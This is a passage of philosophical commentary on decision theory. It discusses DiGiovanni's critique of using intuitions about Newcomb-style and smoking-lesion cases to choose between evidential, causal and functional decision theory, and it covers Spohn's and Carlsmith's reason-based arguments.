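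A commenter on Treutlein's post had already made a related complaint, that if Treutlein can declare one-boxing correct and infer that EDT is the right theory, someone else can declare two-boxing correct and rule out EDT by the same reasoning. The commenter asked for evidence that EDT would benefit patients in cases that don't involve Omega.

One could object that strong intuitions may track reasons nobody has managed to state, but DiGiovanni thinks this probably matters little. We have plenty of practice at finding reasons that are easy to put into words, so we have some grounds to trust our hunches about them. But we have had very little feedback on hunches about reasons that take years to articulate. He says well-designed studies of people's track records could change his mind.

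His criticism fits Omega's coin better than it fits the robots. Treutlein relies on the thought that one-boxing plainly wins, while Demski also explains what he thinks EDT gets wrong, which is that it changes an act's value merely because the act makes some hidden inputs more probable. A reader can assess that explanation without relying on intuitions about robots that smoke. But Demski can't settle the matter by pointing to the 10 units that each smoke-lover would gain, because that compares what the same robot would get from two different acts, which is CDT's comparison. An EDT supporter compares the robots that smoke with those that refrain. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton make the general point that we can't choose a theory by asking which performs best, because the theories define better performance differently.

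Tests of coherence don't assume that any particular verdict is right, but his objection still partly applies to them. DiGiovanni also distrusts arguments that criticise a pattern of choices across several situations without saying what is wrong with any one of them, and he suspects that this undermines most Dutch-book arguments. The comparison of the two towns has the same problem. It shows that FDT treats them differently, but an objector still has to explain why the doctor's prediction shouldn't matter. Reversals over a tiny change in payoff are more telling, because the theory's defenders have to justify them and the theory provides no reason for them.

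The alternative is to start from reasons and accept whatever verdicts follow. DiGiovanni cites Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 argument for one-boxing as an example. On Spohn's account, an agent who deliberates in front of the boxes is discovering what she was committed to all along. Her commitment came before the prediction and influenced it, so even CDT recommends one-boxing. The same account gives a different result for a lesion, because the commitment comes after the lesion and can't influence it. A CDT agent would then one-box and smoke, as FDT recommends, without having to think of herself as an algorithm.

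DiGiovanni's other example comes from Joe Carlsmith, who argues that managing the news seems less objectionable if physics fixes both the past and the future, since it is then no stranger to think of oneself as making a difference to the past than to the future. This supports Alice in taking Bet 2. But a smoker can make the same argument about her lesion, so anyone who accepts it in Alice's case needs a further reason to go on smoking.
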